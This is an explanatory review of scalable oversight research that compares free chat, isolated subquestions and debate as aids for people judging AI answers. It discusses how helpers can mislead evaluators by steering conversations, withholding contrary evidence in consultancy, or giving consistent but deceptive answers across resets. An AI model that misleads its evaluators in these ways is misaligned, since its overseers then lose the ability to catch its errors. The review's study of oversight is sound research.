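# Interactive dialogue and separate subquestions as ways to help people evaluate AI outputs

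## Conversation and separate subquestions as help for an evaluator

People train and test AI models partly by judging what the models produce. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to turn a raw language model into an assistant, raters score or compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that score well. This depends on raters being able to tell good answers from bad. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity* that when raters can't, their scores may reward answers that only look good, such as misleading claims and flattery.

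Human raters are already less accurate than AI on some ordinary tasks. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked online workers whether single sentences written by a chatbot were factually accurate. The average worker was right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which used a mixture of exam questions, long documents, fact-finding and deception cases. The majority vote of several people scored 49.9%, while GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, scored 68.9%.

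Research mathematics is a more extreme case. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model in October 2026, with results on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later over a sign error. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results come with complete computer-checked proofs. People have to check the other results by reading the arguments.

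Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising a system that may be better than its supervisors at most of what a task requires. A common answer is to have an AI, the helper, assist the person who must decide, the evaluator. The helper may be the same model that wrote the output. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a contract several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. If a second AI points to a few suspect lines, a person can quickly judge whether they contain a flaw. Such arrangements remain largely experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

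### The two formats

In free dialogue, the evaluator and the helper exchange messages, and each reply can draw on everything either has written. An isolated subquestion is a part of the task that a person or model answers without seeing the other parts. The evaluator, or a fixed rule, then combines the answers. The two ideas often appear as separate remedies. For example, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) asks how anyone could check an AI's summary of 1,000 people's opinions, and lists AI assistance and task decomposition as distinct approaches.

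The use of separate subquestions owes much to the research organisation Ought, which presented its project on factored cognition in May 2018. Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses the term for any mechanism that breaks sophisticated thinking into many small and mostly independent tasks. For example, a person with 15 minutes to answer a question about an unfamiliar branch of physics might hand up to 100 tasks to hypothetical copies of themselves, who are equally able and answer instantly. Each copy would have 100 assistants of its own, and so on. Ought wanted to know what such a tree of people, each thinking for a short time, could and could not work out. The answer mattered for Iterated Distillation and Amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for building AI that follows human intentions, in which a model learns to imitate people's small reasoning steps and developers then apply the learned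 behaviour repeatedly. Ought's *Factored Cognition* primer, a 2022 tutorial, adds that people can supervise the steps of such a process as well as its final result. Using subquestions to help one evaluator check one output is a more modest application of the idea.

### Four choices, and two kinds of isolation

Four design choices separate the formats.

| Choice | Free dialogue | Isolated subquestions |
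|---|---|---|
| Who picks the questions | The evaluator, along the way | Someone in advance, or a model that splits the task |
| What the helper sees when it answers | The whole exchange so far | One question and the material supplied with it |
| What the evaluator sees when judging | The whole exchange | All the answers, or only one part |
| Follow-up questions | At any point | None, or a new question to a fresh copy |

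A designer can set each of these separately, and real systems often fall between the columns. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for checking debt cases in which the defendant never responded. Lawyers and court staff in Los Angeles decided on seven legal requirements beforehand and split them into smaller ones. For each smaller requirement, a language model retrieves passages from the case file and gives a recommendation with quotations. Some later steps can use what earlier steps found, so the steps are only partly isolated, and the reviewer sees all the recommendations together with the original file. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. No group chatted with the model instead, so the trial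 doesn't measure how much of the gain came from splitting up the task.

It also matters who is isolated. The experimenter can isolate the helper by sending each question to a copy of the model that has no access to the rest of the exchange. The copy cannot fit its answer to earlier answers, and if two copies contradict each other, the evaluator has caught an error. Shah and colleagues describe a version of this inside debate, a protocol in which two AIs argue before a human judge. One debater may erase the other's memory of the discussion so far, ask it whether some proposition is true, and bring the answer back into the debate, where contradicting it brings a penalty. This isolates the debater being questioned, but not the judge. The theoretical case for putting short questions to separate copies starts from the same concern that a model may change its story.

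To isolate the evaluator, the experimenter shows each human judge only one part of the material, as Ought did in experiments with arguments about movie reviews. No single person then has to withstand a long, persuasive text, but nobody can notice that the parts fail to fit together. Isolating the judges also doesn't isolate the helper, since a single helper that wrote all the parts could still have planned them as a whole.

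### One lease, checked both ways

In an invented case, a tenant with a forty-page, 24-month lease wants to leave after 14 months. An AI model reads the lease and concludes that the tenant may end it at any time after month 12 on 60 days' written notice. A volunteer at an advice centre, who has no legal training and only 15 minutes, has to decide whether to pass this conclusion on to the tenant. The model is wrong. Clause 14 does contain the right, but Schedule C withdraws it for "reduced-rent units", and the table on the first page lists this flat as one.

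Suppose the volunteer asks a helper where the right comes from, and the helper correctly quotes clause 14. The volunteer then asks whether an email counts as written notice and what happens to the deposit. The helper answers both questions correctly, but each answer moves the conversation further into clause 14 and away from Schedule C. When the volunteer finally asks whether anything else in the lease matters, the helper has already treated the claim as true in several messages. It could reply that the schedules mostly concern rent and fittings, which would be consistent with those messages and nearly accurate. A helper trained to win agreement might steer the conversation this way, but so might one that only stays consistent with its earlier replies.

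Yet the conversation can also settle the matter quickly. If the volunteer asks whether any schedule limits clause 14, and the helper answers honestly, the obvious next question is whether this flat is a reduced-rent unit. Those two questions are enough, and nobody has to plan them in advance.

Now suppose the advice centre keeps a standing list of questions for such claims: which clause lets the tenant leave early, how much notice the tenant must give, and whether any schedule limits the right. The centre sends each question to a fresh copy of the helper, along with the pages that seem relevant but without the model's claim. The copy with the schedules has given no earlier answer that it might defend, and it reports that the right does not extend to reduced-rent units, which the volunteer never heard in the conversation. But that copy does not have the first page, so it cannot tell whether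 the exception applies to this flat. The volunteer now has three correct answers but still doesn't know whether the flat is a reduced-rent unit, a question that only someone who had already read Schedule C would have known to put on the list.

Xu and colleagues note the same weakness in earlier work on decomposition, where subtasks can be too vague or lose their context. A partial fix is to give every copy the entire lease while still hiding the claim and the other answers. Each copy then reads more, which costs more, but it can look up the first page itself and has no previous reply to defend.

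Splitting a long argument may fail for another reason. Shah and colleagues describe what debate researchers call obfuscated arguments, in which a claim breaks down into many smaller claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. An evaluator who checks a few of the smaller claims will probably find nothing wrong.

### What to measure

The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of items on which the evaluator's final verdict is right, but it can leave out a lot. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 65 of them correctly, and evaluators try to reach the right answer to each, first alone and then with a helper.

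| | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the model is right (65 items) | 50 | 58 |
| Right where the model is wrong (35 items) | 12 | 7 |
| Accuracy | 62% | 65% |
| Correction rate | 34% | 20% |

The correction rate is the share of the model's wrong answers on which the evaluator reaches the right one. It fell from 12 of 35 to 7 of 35. Accuracy rose by three points, but the evaluators got worse at correcting the model's mistakes, which is the reason for having them. Their 65% accuracy is also the same as the model's score without an evaluator.

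The three-point gain depends on the mix of items as well. The help adds 8 correct verdicts for every 65 items the model gets right and removes 5 for every 35 it gets wrong. If *p* is the share of items the model gets right, and those two rates stay fixed, then

change in accuracy = *p* × 8/65 − (1 − *p*) × 5/35.

At *p* = 0.65 this gives the gain of three points. The gain falls to zero at about 0.54 and becomes a loss of three to four points at 0.40. The same help would therefore do harm on questions chosen because the model struggles with them, and such struggles are a common reason to call in a person.

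Some experimenters report results separately for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong. When Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers to questions where it had low confidence, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, but the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

Over-reliance means accepting the helper's answer when it is wrong and the evaluator could have done better. Worledge and colleagues measured it in this strict sense by counting the wrong recommendations that assisted reviewers accepted in cases that unassisted reviewers had judged correctly. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for any failure to detect an error in a faulty output. In the example above, the looser measure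 would count all 28 errors that the aided evaluators missed. The strict one would count at least five, because it leaves out errors that the same people would have missed without help.

Manipulability is how easily a helper that argues for a false answer can move the evaluator towards it. To measure it, an experimenter has to assign the helper to argue for the false answer. A test with an honest but fallible helper can reveal over-reliance, but it doesn't measure manipulability.

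Helping an evaluator takes the evaluator's time, computing for the helper and labour to prepare questions. Conversation needs little preparation but takes up the evaluator's time on every item. With a fixed list, the work comes early. The legal checklist in Los Angeles went through several rounds of revision, which is reasonable for a court that sends up to 30,000 such requests a year to manual review but would make little sense for a single lease.

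### Sandwiching

To score any of this except cost, the experimenter needs to know the right answers while the evaluator does not. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a way to arrange this, called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then looks for ways to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgements. For example, people who cannot program might supervise a coding model, or people who know only one language might use a dictionary to supervise a translation model. Cotra's list of possible aids includes models that help people form better judgements and splitting a problem among many people.

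*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design. The non-experts may use the model however they like but may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts score the result only once the non-experts are satisfied with it. If it falls short, the researchers revise the method and begin again. They aim to find a method that non-experts can get right on the first attempt, since no experts will be available once models outperform everyone.

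In their first experiment, Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using answer keys instead of experts. The experiment therefore tested the simplest kind of help, plain chat with an unreliable assistant. The full design is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who want a piece of software but cannot fully specify or check it, and measures how close their supervision comes to an expert's.

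A sandwiching experiment reproduces only part of the future problem. Experimenters often create the knowledge gap by withholding a text from the evaluator, which, as Shah and colleagues point out, leaves the evaluator's ability to reason intact. A model that also reasoned better or argued more persuasively than the evaluator would be harder to check than one that had only read more.

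## Free chat with an unreliable assistant: the 2022 Anthropic experiment and its retests

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran the first test of sandwiching by giving people a chat assistant and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters, trained with human feedback to be helpful in conversation. The researchers expected it to know more than the participants but still make frequent mistakes.

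One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other came from QuALITY, a reading test about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question, so they needed the assistant to find information in the story.

A data-labelling firm hired five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 alone, so any benefit of practice would favour the unaided answers. The interface revealed the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked, though real evaluators don't get that feedback. Participants seem to have learned little from it, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second half of the work.

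The researchers then dropped one of the five people from each task. On MMLU that person scored 84% alone, while the other four averaged 57%. On QuALITY the figures were 89% and 49%. The experiment was designed for evaluators who know less than the model, so excluding people who outscore it follows from the design. But this leaves only eight people and removes the two the assistant was least likely to help.

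| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66% | 50% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best baseline | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90% | 94% |

For the best baseline, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, and a second model, trained to predict human preferences, chose which version to base the answer on. One person chatting with the assistant beat this baseline by about ten points on both tasks. The assistant raised people's scores by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY, but experts still scored much higher.

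People's confidence rose along with their accuracy, but on MMLU it rose too far, from an average of 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The weighted vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the method allowed, on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. About 16 of its 22 wrong answers on MMLU were therefore near-certain, as were about 11 of 14 on QuALITY. An organisation that sent only the doubtful answers to an expert would have missed most of the errors.

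Participants also needed a lot of conversation to get this help. They averaged 10.9 turns per MMLU question and 6.3 per QuALITY question, where the number was probably lower because of the time limit.

### Splitting up the question inside the chat

The experiment counts as free dialogue, but what many participants did with this freedom looks a lot like asking separate subquestions.

The interface had a reset button that cleared the conversation from the model's memory but left the old messages on the participant's screen. Participants read in the instructions that resetting might help because the assistant rarely contradicted itself, so one mistake would often affect everything it wrote afterwards. On MMLU, they used the button twice per question on average.

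In their notes, participants described two habits that go well with resetting. One was to ask for many specific facts and definitions before asking for help with the whole question. One participant wrote that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". The other was to turn each answer option into a separate true-or-false question, reset after each one, and look for signs of doubt or inconsistency. Participants felt that these narrower questions kept the assistant on topic and gave it less room to invent a plausible context for its answer.

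In one randomly chosen transcript, the participant had to identify the kind of provision in a land deed that limited later building to single-family houses on plots of at least two acres. The participant first described the case without the answer options, and the assistant called the provision a restrictive covenant, which wasn't one of the options. After a reset, the participant asked in turn what a negative covenant, an affirmative covenant and a covenant for quiet enjoyment were, and then which of them would cover a limit on plot size. The assistant chose the negative covenant. The participant also asked about easements, then reset again and pasted in the whole case with all four options. The assistant again chose the negative covenant, which was correct.

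The evaluator saw all the answers, while the helper often saw only a fragment. The evaluator could also read one answer before deciding what the next fresh copy of the helper should explain.

With only five minutes, the QuALITY participants almost never reset. Instead, they asked for quotations and searched the story to check that the quotations were real. Even a paraphrase could help if it mentioned an unusual name or object they could search for. This checking doesn't depend on whether the assistant contradicts itself, because the evidence is in the story. It worked better for factual questions than for questions about a story's message, where the assistant tended to invent things.

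Splitting and resetting did not always expose an error. Bowman and colleagues print one conversation as an example of a participant accepting a false claim. The question was which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The participant reset the chat and asked whether it was true that laissez-faire leadership produced the most. The assistant said this was false and that the group with a democratic leader had produced the most. After another reset, the participant asked the same about authoritarian leadership. The assistant said this was also false and credited a "participative" style. The participant chose "democratic", but the right answer was "authoritarian".

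The two replies did contradict each other, since laissez-faire leadership came last in one and authoritarian leadership came last in the other. That might have warned the participant that the assistant didn't know the experiment well. But the assistant rejected the authoritarian option in both replies, and a reset can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

This evidence doesn't show how much splitting questions into parts helped. Participants chose their own tactics and usually combined several on one question, and no comparison group chatted without them. Participants explained in their notes why they thought the tactics worked, but their ten-point advantage over the model could have had another cause.

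### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, obtained the transcripts and found that longer conversations were associated with worse answers on MMLU. Participants who reached the right answer had sent 4.52 messages on average, compared with 5.60 for those who reached a wrong one. Each additional message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer. For someone who starts with a 75% chance of being right, that is a drop of a little more than one percentage point per message. People who sent more than one message were significantly less likely to be right than those who sent one or none, and people who reset the chat at least once were less likely to be right than those who never did.

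Bowman's team had also repeated the experiment with a stronger model and shared those transcripts. The gap was larger with that model, where conversations averaged 3.61 messages for right answers and 5.80 for wrong ones. On QuALITY, conversation length made no significant difference with either model.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that many MMLU participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise took the model's. In *Confirmation Bias*, the shorter version for the AAAI conference, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) add that accuracy was highest when participants didn't message the assistant at all, as one would expect if they already knew the answers to those questions.

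A rough calculation shows how far the strategy could go. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses among the four options on the rest. Their accuracy alone is then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

An accuracy of 57% gives a *k* of about 0.43. Now suppose that the person stops guessing and takes the model's answer instead, which is right with probability *m*. Accuracy becomes

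*k* + (1 − *k*) × *m*.

With the model's direct accuracy of 57%, this comes to about 76%, close to the participants' actual score of 75%. So their whole gain on MMLU could have come from asking the assistant when they were stuck, without noticing any of its mistakes.

The calculation favors the strategy by assuming that people always recognize when they know the answer, and that the model does as well on the questions that stump them as on the others. Hard questions are probably hard for both. Some of the real gain may therefore have come from careful questioning, but the result alone isn't enough to distinguish that from simple deference.

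For QuALITY, the 2026 version argues that the strategy would have helped little, because the time limit kept people from reading the story. That may be slightly overstated, since unaided participants still scored 49%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so they must have learned something from skimming. Still, the same calculation gives only 72%, five points below people's score with the assistant. Searching the story for the assistant's quotations could account for the difference.

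Which explanation is right matters because deference adds less as models improve. In the formula above, the pair beats the model by *k* × (1 − *m*), which is about 18 points when *m* is 0.57, 7 when it is 0.84, and 2 when it is 0.95. If the model already correctly answers every question the person knows the answer to, the pair does no better than the model alone.

### Why longer chats went with worse answers

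The reanalysis doesn't show that talking to the assistant made people's answers worse. People probably talk longer when a question is hard, and hard questions get more wrong answers whatever approach people take. Someone following the deference strategy, for example, only starts a conversation when they don't know the answer.

An experiment with medical students shows this kind of selection directly. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*, Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025) had students answer 50 paediatrics questions alone, then choose which ones to discuss with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, before answering again. The students chose the hard ones. Their first answers were right on 53.7% of the questions they discussed, 76.7% of those where they saw the model's answer but had no real discussion, and 89.7% of those where they got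 no response from the model. The model was also less accurate on the discussed questions (75.3%) than on those where the students only saw its answer (90.1%).

Accuracy still rose on the discussed questions. The initially weaker partner, usually the student, improved from 52.6% to 81.5%, and the stronger partner improved from 76.8% to 82.7%. Both final scores are lower than the 90.8% that students reached on questions where they only saw the model's answer. Comparing only the final scores would therefore make discussion look harmful, even though accuracy rose during the discussions.

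This doesn't prove that discussion beats reading the model's answer, since the students chose the questions rather than being assigned them at random. But Sheffer and colleagues calculated how much the pairs could have gained without conversation, by following a rule for when to defer. The rule keeps the stronger partner's answer except at confidence levels where the other partner is more often right. To measure the model's confidence, the researchers asked it each question ten times and counted how often it gave the same answer. On 106 of 561 questions, the stronger partner had low confidence and was right only 24.5% of the time, while the other partner was right 67.0% of the time. Switching on those questions would have added 8.0 points, more than the 5.9 that the actual conversations added, although the rule uses the answer key in hindsight to decide when to switch.

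### A stronger assistant

If people's own knowledge explains much of the gain on MMLU, the gain should shrink with a better model. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) test this in *ChatBench*. For their main study, they recruited 650 online workers to answer MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, partly alone and partly with a chatbot. The chatbot was either GPT-4o, a strong OpenAI model at the time, or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller Meta model.

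On mathematics, people chatting with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Across all subjects, the pair's accuracy was below GPT-4o's on 57% of the questions and above it on 15%. With the weaker Llama model, the pair's accuracy was below the model's on 39% and above it on 44%. We would expect this if the deference explanation were right, although Chang and colleagues also found that the weaker model made more mistakes for people to catch, and that people sometimes caught them.

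Chatting still helped people far more often than it misled them. Some participants answered each question alone before using the chatbot. With its help, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. But an evaluator has to do better than the model, so improving on one's own unaided answers isn't enough.

To see where people lost accuracy that GPT-4o had on its own, the researchers looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o, given the complete question, had answered correctly in all 50 trials. In 36% of these conversations, the chatbot gave the right answer but the person didn't use it. In 43% it never gave a clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. In most of the conversations, the person didn't pass on the question as written. They often asked a related but ambiguous question, for example one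 that left out a number needed for the calculation.

Splitting up a question carries the same risk, as the lease example showed. The participant who asked about the land deed guarded against it by pasting in the full question at the end.

Chang and colleagues also found that the score for "the model alone" depends heavily on how the experimenter asks the question. When the model could reply only with a letter, its score differed from what people achieved with it by 21 points on average, compared with 10 points when it could answer freely. The 2022 experiment measured the model's direct accuracy by the letter it assigned the highest probability, so the 57% figure may understate what a participant could get by asking once. The best-baseline figure of 66% is a fairer comparison.

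### When people can't answer the question themselves

Recchia and colleagues designed an experiment in which people's own knowledge would help very little. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-choice questions. The questions were about contract law, evidence law, surgery, and which of two sentences was grammatical in Lojban, an invented language. On their own, participants were right 55% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

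The assistant was GPT-3.5, specified in the 2026 version as gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, although the 2025 text also mentions GPT-4 in places. When asked directly, it correctly answered exactly three of each participant's four questions. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right, and they could not look anything up elsewhere.

A tutorial taught all participants the tactics from the 2022 experiment. It recommended asking about specific facts first, asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question after a reset, and checking whether the assistant would repeat single facts from a long explanation when asked in a new conversation. They spent a median of 18 minutes on the tutorial and then about seven minutes on each question.

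After chatting, participants were right 71% of the time, 16 points better than before but significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting the assistant's direct answer every time. Half the participants knew that they could earn a £6 bonus if their way of questioning also worked when an AI imitated it, but knowing this made no significant difference.

Participants did much worse on questions where the model's direct answer was wrong than on those where it was right. Each participant faced one question of the first kind, for a total of 192, and they answered 72 of these correctly (37.5%). Guessing between the two options would have got about half right. On the 576 questions where the model was right, the overall score implies that participants answered about 82% correctly, so they rejected roughly 100 correct answers while catching 72 wrong ones.

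The conversations raised the odds participants gave the model's direct answer about 4.5-fold when that answer was right and about 2.2-fold when it was wrong. So people did respond to the quality of what they heard, but talking with a mistaken assistant usually left them more convinced of the mistake.

This was not the result of deliberate deception. The assistant wasn't instructed to defend its direct answer and sometimes argued for the other one, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily people can be manipulated.

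### Seeing both sides first

Half of the participants read two short model-written arguments, one for each option, before they started chatting. This amounts to a debate with one turn per side, followed by free conversation. The arguments were meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports a belief one already holds. Someone who has just read a decent case for option B may be slower to settle on option A.

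Participants were right 73% of the time with the arguments and 69% of the time without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only the group without the arguments did significantly worse than the model alone.

On the questions that the model got wrong, however, participants who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate, and Recchia and colleagues found no similar drop in accuracy on the questions it got right. Because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, even a large improvement on those would add little to the overall score. If the whole four-point difference came from them, accuracy on those questions would have improved by 16 points. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

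However, participants who had read the arguments gave somewhat less accurate probabilities overall. Their Brier score, which measures the error of probability forecasts, was 0.376, against 0.329 for the others (lower is better). This is probably because the others trusted the model more, and the model was right three times out of four.

### The 72 corrected errors

The researchers read the transcripts and participants' notes for all 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In many of these conversations, the participant did not detect a false claim.

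In 20 of them, the assistant supported the correct answer during the chat and never clearly reversed itself, so the participants only had to believe it. It had answered wrongly when the researchers prepared the questions, but the participant's wording or chance produced a different reply. Another four people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, one consulted an outside source, one already knew the answer, and six learned nothing useful but happened to be right.

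In the remaining 40 conversations, participants drew contradictory statements out of the assistant, pieced together the right answer from several lines of questioning, or did both. These cases make up about a fifth of the 192 errors and best fit the idea of an evaluator cross-examining a model. They show that people with no expertise can sometimes do this successfully in a few minutes. Because all participants took the same tutorial, the experiment can't show whether the recommended resets and separate questions made such successes more common.

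Recchia and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3.5 could learn good questioning from the participants. For each participant, they showed the model that person's conversation, told it to imitate the strategy, and had it answer 72 new questions on which it normally scored 75%. No strategy raised accuracy by the ten points needed for the bonus, but one came close, at 84.9%. That participant had held particularly long conversations. The researchers think the length mainly gave the model more steps in which to revise its answer, much as a model often does better when it writes out its reasoning. So a long chat can sometimes improve the model's answer, even if it doesn't help the person judge it.

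Most of the genuine corrections depended on the assistant contradicting itself, which GPT-3.5 did fairly readily. Recchia and colleagues expect this to work less well on stronger models. A model that consistently holds a false belief will repeat it after every reset, and one that is good at deceiving people could give consistent answers across separate conversations.

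## Debates that judges can question and debates they only read

When people in the free-chat experiments corrected a wrong answer, it was often because the assistant had contradicted itself. A debate judge doesn't have to wait for a contradiction, because a second AI argues for the opposite answer and tries to expose the first one's mistakes. The judge may not need to ask questions, so experimenters can either let the judge question the debaters during the debate or provide only the finished debate to read. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested both formats with human judges.

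### What the judge does

The judge sees a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, one right and one wrong, but not the story. Two copies of an AI model have the full text, and each defends one answer for three rounds. They write at the same time, so neither sees the other's new argument until the next round. They make their case in the first round, criticise the opponent's in the second and reply to the criticism in the third. The judge then gives each answer a probability, and the answer with the higher probability counts as the verdict.

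Debaters can quote the story, and a program marks each quotation as verified if it matches the text exactly. For example, one debater quoted the narrator's "Good-by, Mr. Gorb" to argue that the narrator did not admire a man who claimed to be an alien. The judge can trust that this line is in the story but must decide what it proves without seeing the surrounding text.

In consultancy, a single AI defends one of the two answers, which the experimenter assigns at random. Someone questions this consultant between rounds, and the judge knows it may be defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues ran two versions of each format.

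| | Advisers | Who asks questions | What the human judge does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Two | Nobody | Reads the finished debate and decides |
| Interactive debate | Two | The human judge | Comments after rounds one and two, then decides |
| Static consultancy | One | GPT-4-Turbo | Reads the finished exchange and decides |
| Interactive consultancy | One | The human judge | Questions the consultant after rounds one and two, then decides |

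A model asks the questions in the static consultancy, so comparing the two consultancy versions shows whether a person's own questions help more than a model's. Only the two debate versions differ in whether any questions are asked.

### The same accuracy with and without questions

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through a platform that vets its workers and paid them $35 an hour. After a training week and a trial week, they kept the 21 whose verdicts agreed most with other people's and who explained their reasoning well. They didn't select judges by accuracy because that would have required an answer key for the hard questions.

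The main test used 47 questions and produced 953 verdicts, split about evenly among the four versions. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For each argument, the model wrote 16 drafts, and another copy that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive one. Each exchange had a 900-word limit, with 150 words per argument for a debater and 300 for a consultant.

Judges were right in 88% of the debates, whether or not they could ask questions. In consultancy, they were right 78% of the time across the static and interactive versions, which did not differ significantly. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both the static (p = 0.001) and interactive (p = 0.048) versions. On a separate set of 24 questions, people who saw only the question and its two answers were right 60% of the time.

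The judges' confidence was also more informative in debate, and if anything they were too cautious. When Khan and colleagues discarded every static-debate verdict given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the verdicts remained, and 94% of those were right. This implies that about two-thirds of all the errors were among the discarded verdicts, so an organisation could have caught them by sending the doubtful third of its cases to an expert. The same policy would have missed most of the weighted vote's errors in the 2022 chat experiment. But the two experiments used different tasks and measured confidence differently, so debate may not be the only reason for the contrast.

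Khan and colleagues report that judges spent more than a thousand hours reaching 6,476 verdicts over the whole project. That is at least nine minutes per verdict, or about $5.40 in wages. They don't give separate times for static and interactive debates, but the interactive ones must have taken longer, because the judge had to write questions and wait 30 to 60 seconds for each new round.

### What the tie can show

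With about 240 verdicts per version, the difference between the two debate versions has a 95% margin of error of roughly six percentage points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because this calculation treats every verdict as independent even though the same 21 people judged the same 47 questions. Judges made errors in 12% of debates, so letting them ask questions could have prevented almost half of those errors, or increased them by half, without the experiment reliably detecting it.

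The judges could also ask questions only twice, and the answers counted toward the debaters' usual word limit. A debater who used 80 words to answer the judge had 70 left for everything else. An evaluator in an ordinary chat can keep asking until the matter is clear.

Khan and colleagues found the result surprising, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever seems most uncertain. Their analysis of the wrong verdicts suggests that questions are of limited use because judges who haven't seen the story can't ask for a passage they don't know exists. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, often missing a decisive line. In 26%, that debater had not properly answered the opponent's arguments. Only 5% involved a judge's question that the debater failed to address, though this figure includes the static debates,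 where judges couldn't ask any.

Debates with and without judges' questions may also have tied because the opponent already does much of the questioning. Each debater has read the story, knows which claims are weak and has a reason to attack them. The comparison measured only what a judge's questions add to the opponent's, so we can infer little from it about how useful questions are in a conversation with a single helper. To test that, Khan and colleagues would have needed a consultancy in which nobody asked questions.

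In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly when GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters. In consultancy, however, AI judges became more accurate as the number of rounds rose to six. Consultants became less persuasive with each round, especially when defending the wrong answer. The researchers suspect that asking more questions made the judge less deferential. But extra rounds also add text and quotations, so the questions may not be what improved accuracy.

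The result may also depend on the task. The judges did not have the text, so a debater could help by quoting the missing part. Someone checking a proof or software may have all the text and still not understand a step, in which case asking for an explanation could help more than another quotation.

### Evidence that the judge never sees

In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant would quote passages that made its answer look plausible and leave out those that contradicted it. Judges often suspected this and asked for the missing evidence, usually without success. They couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding contrary passages or none existed. The volunteer with the lease had a similar problem, since nothing in the conversation pointed to Schedule C. In a debate, the opponent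 has the same text and benefits from quoting what the other side left out.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had already found this with people in place of AI. Their 19 participants, most from New York University's debate team, took turns as judges and debaters. The questions came from the same collection of stories, and debaters could again reveal short, verified quotations. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The researchers traced 52% of the consultancy errors to consultants who kept the relevant evidence from the judge, and they expect this problem to get worse as consultants become more skilled. In debate, 46% of the errors involved an important argument or piece of evidence that the honest debater had missed, which should happen less often as debaters become more skilled.

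All the judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment could ask questions, so it offers no comparison with judges who only read the debate. The judges also decided when to stop. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they continued. A judge at 80% therefore had reason to continue only if they expected another round to raise that probability to at least about 83%. Judges sometimes stopped too early. In 33% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had ended the session after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before the debaters could respond to the judge's reasoning. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three partly to avoid this.

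Sessions averaged about 1,000 words. Judges reached better verdicts in debates than in consultancies, even though debates were only 68% as long and used 61% as much quoted text. Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that debate will also help evaluators more than open-ended dialogue of the kind Bowman and colleagues tested. They didn't test that directly, and their consultant is a poor stand-in for a chat assistant because chat assistants aren't told to defend wrong answers.

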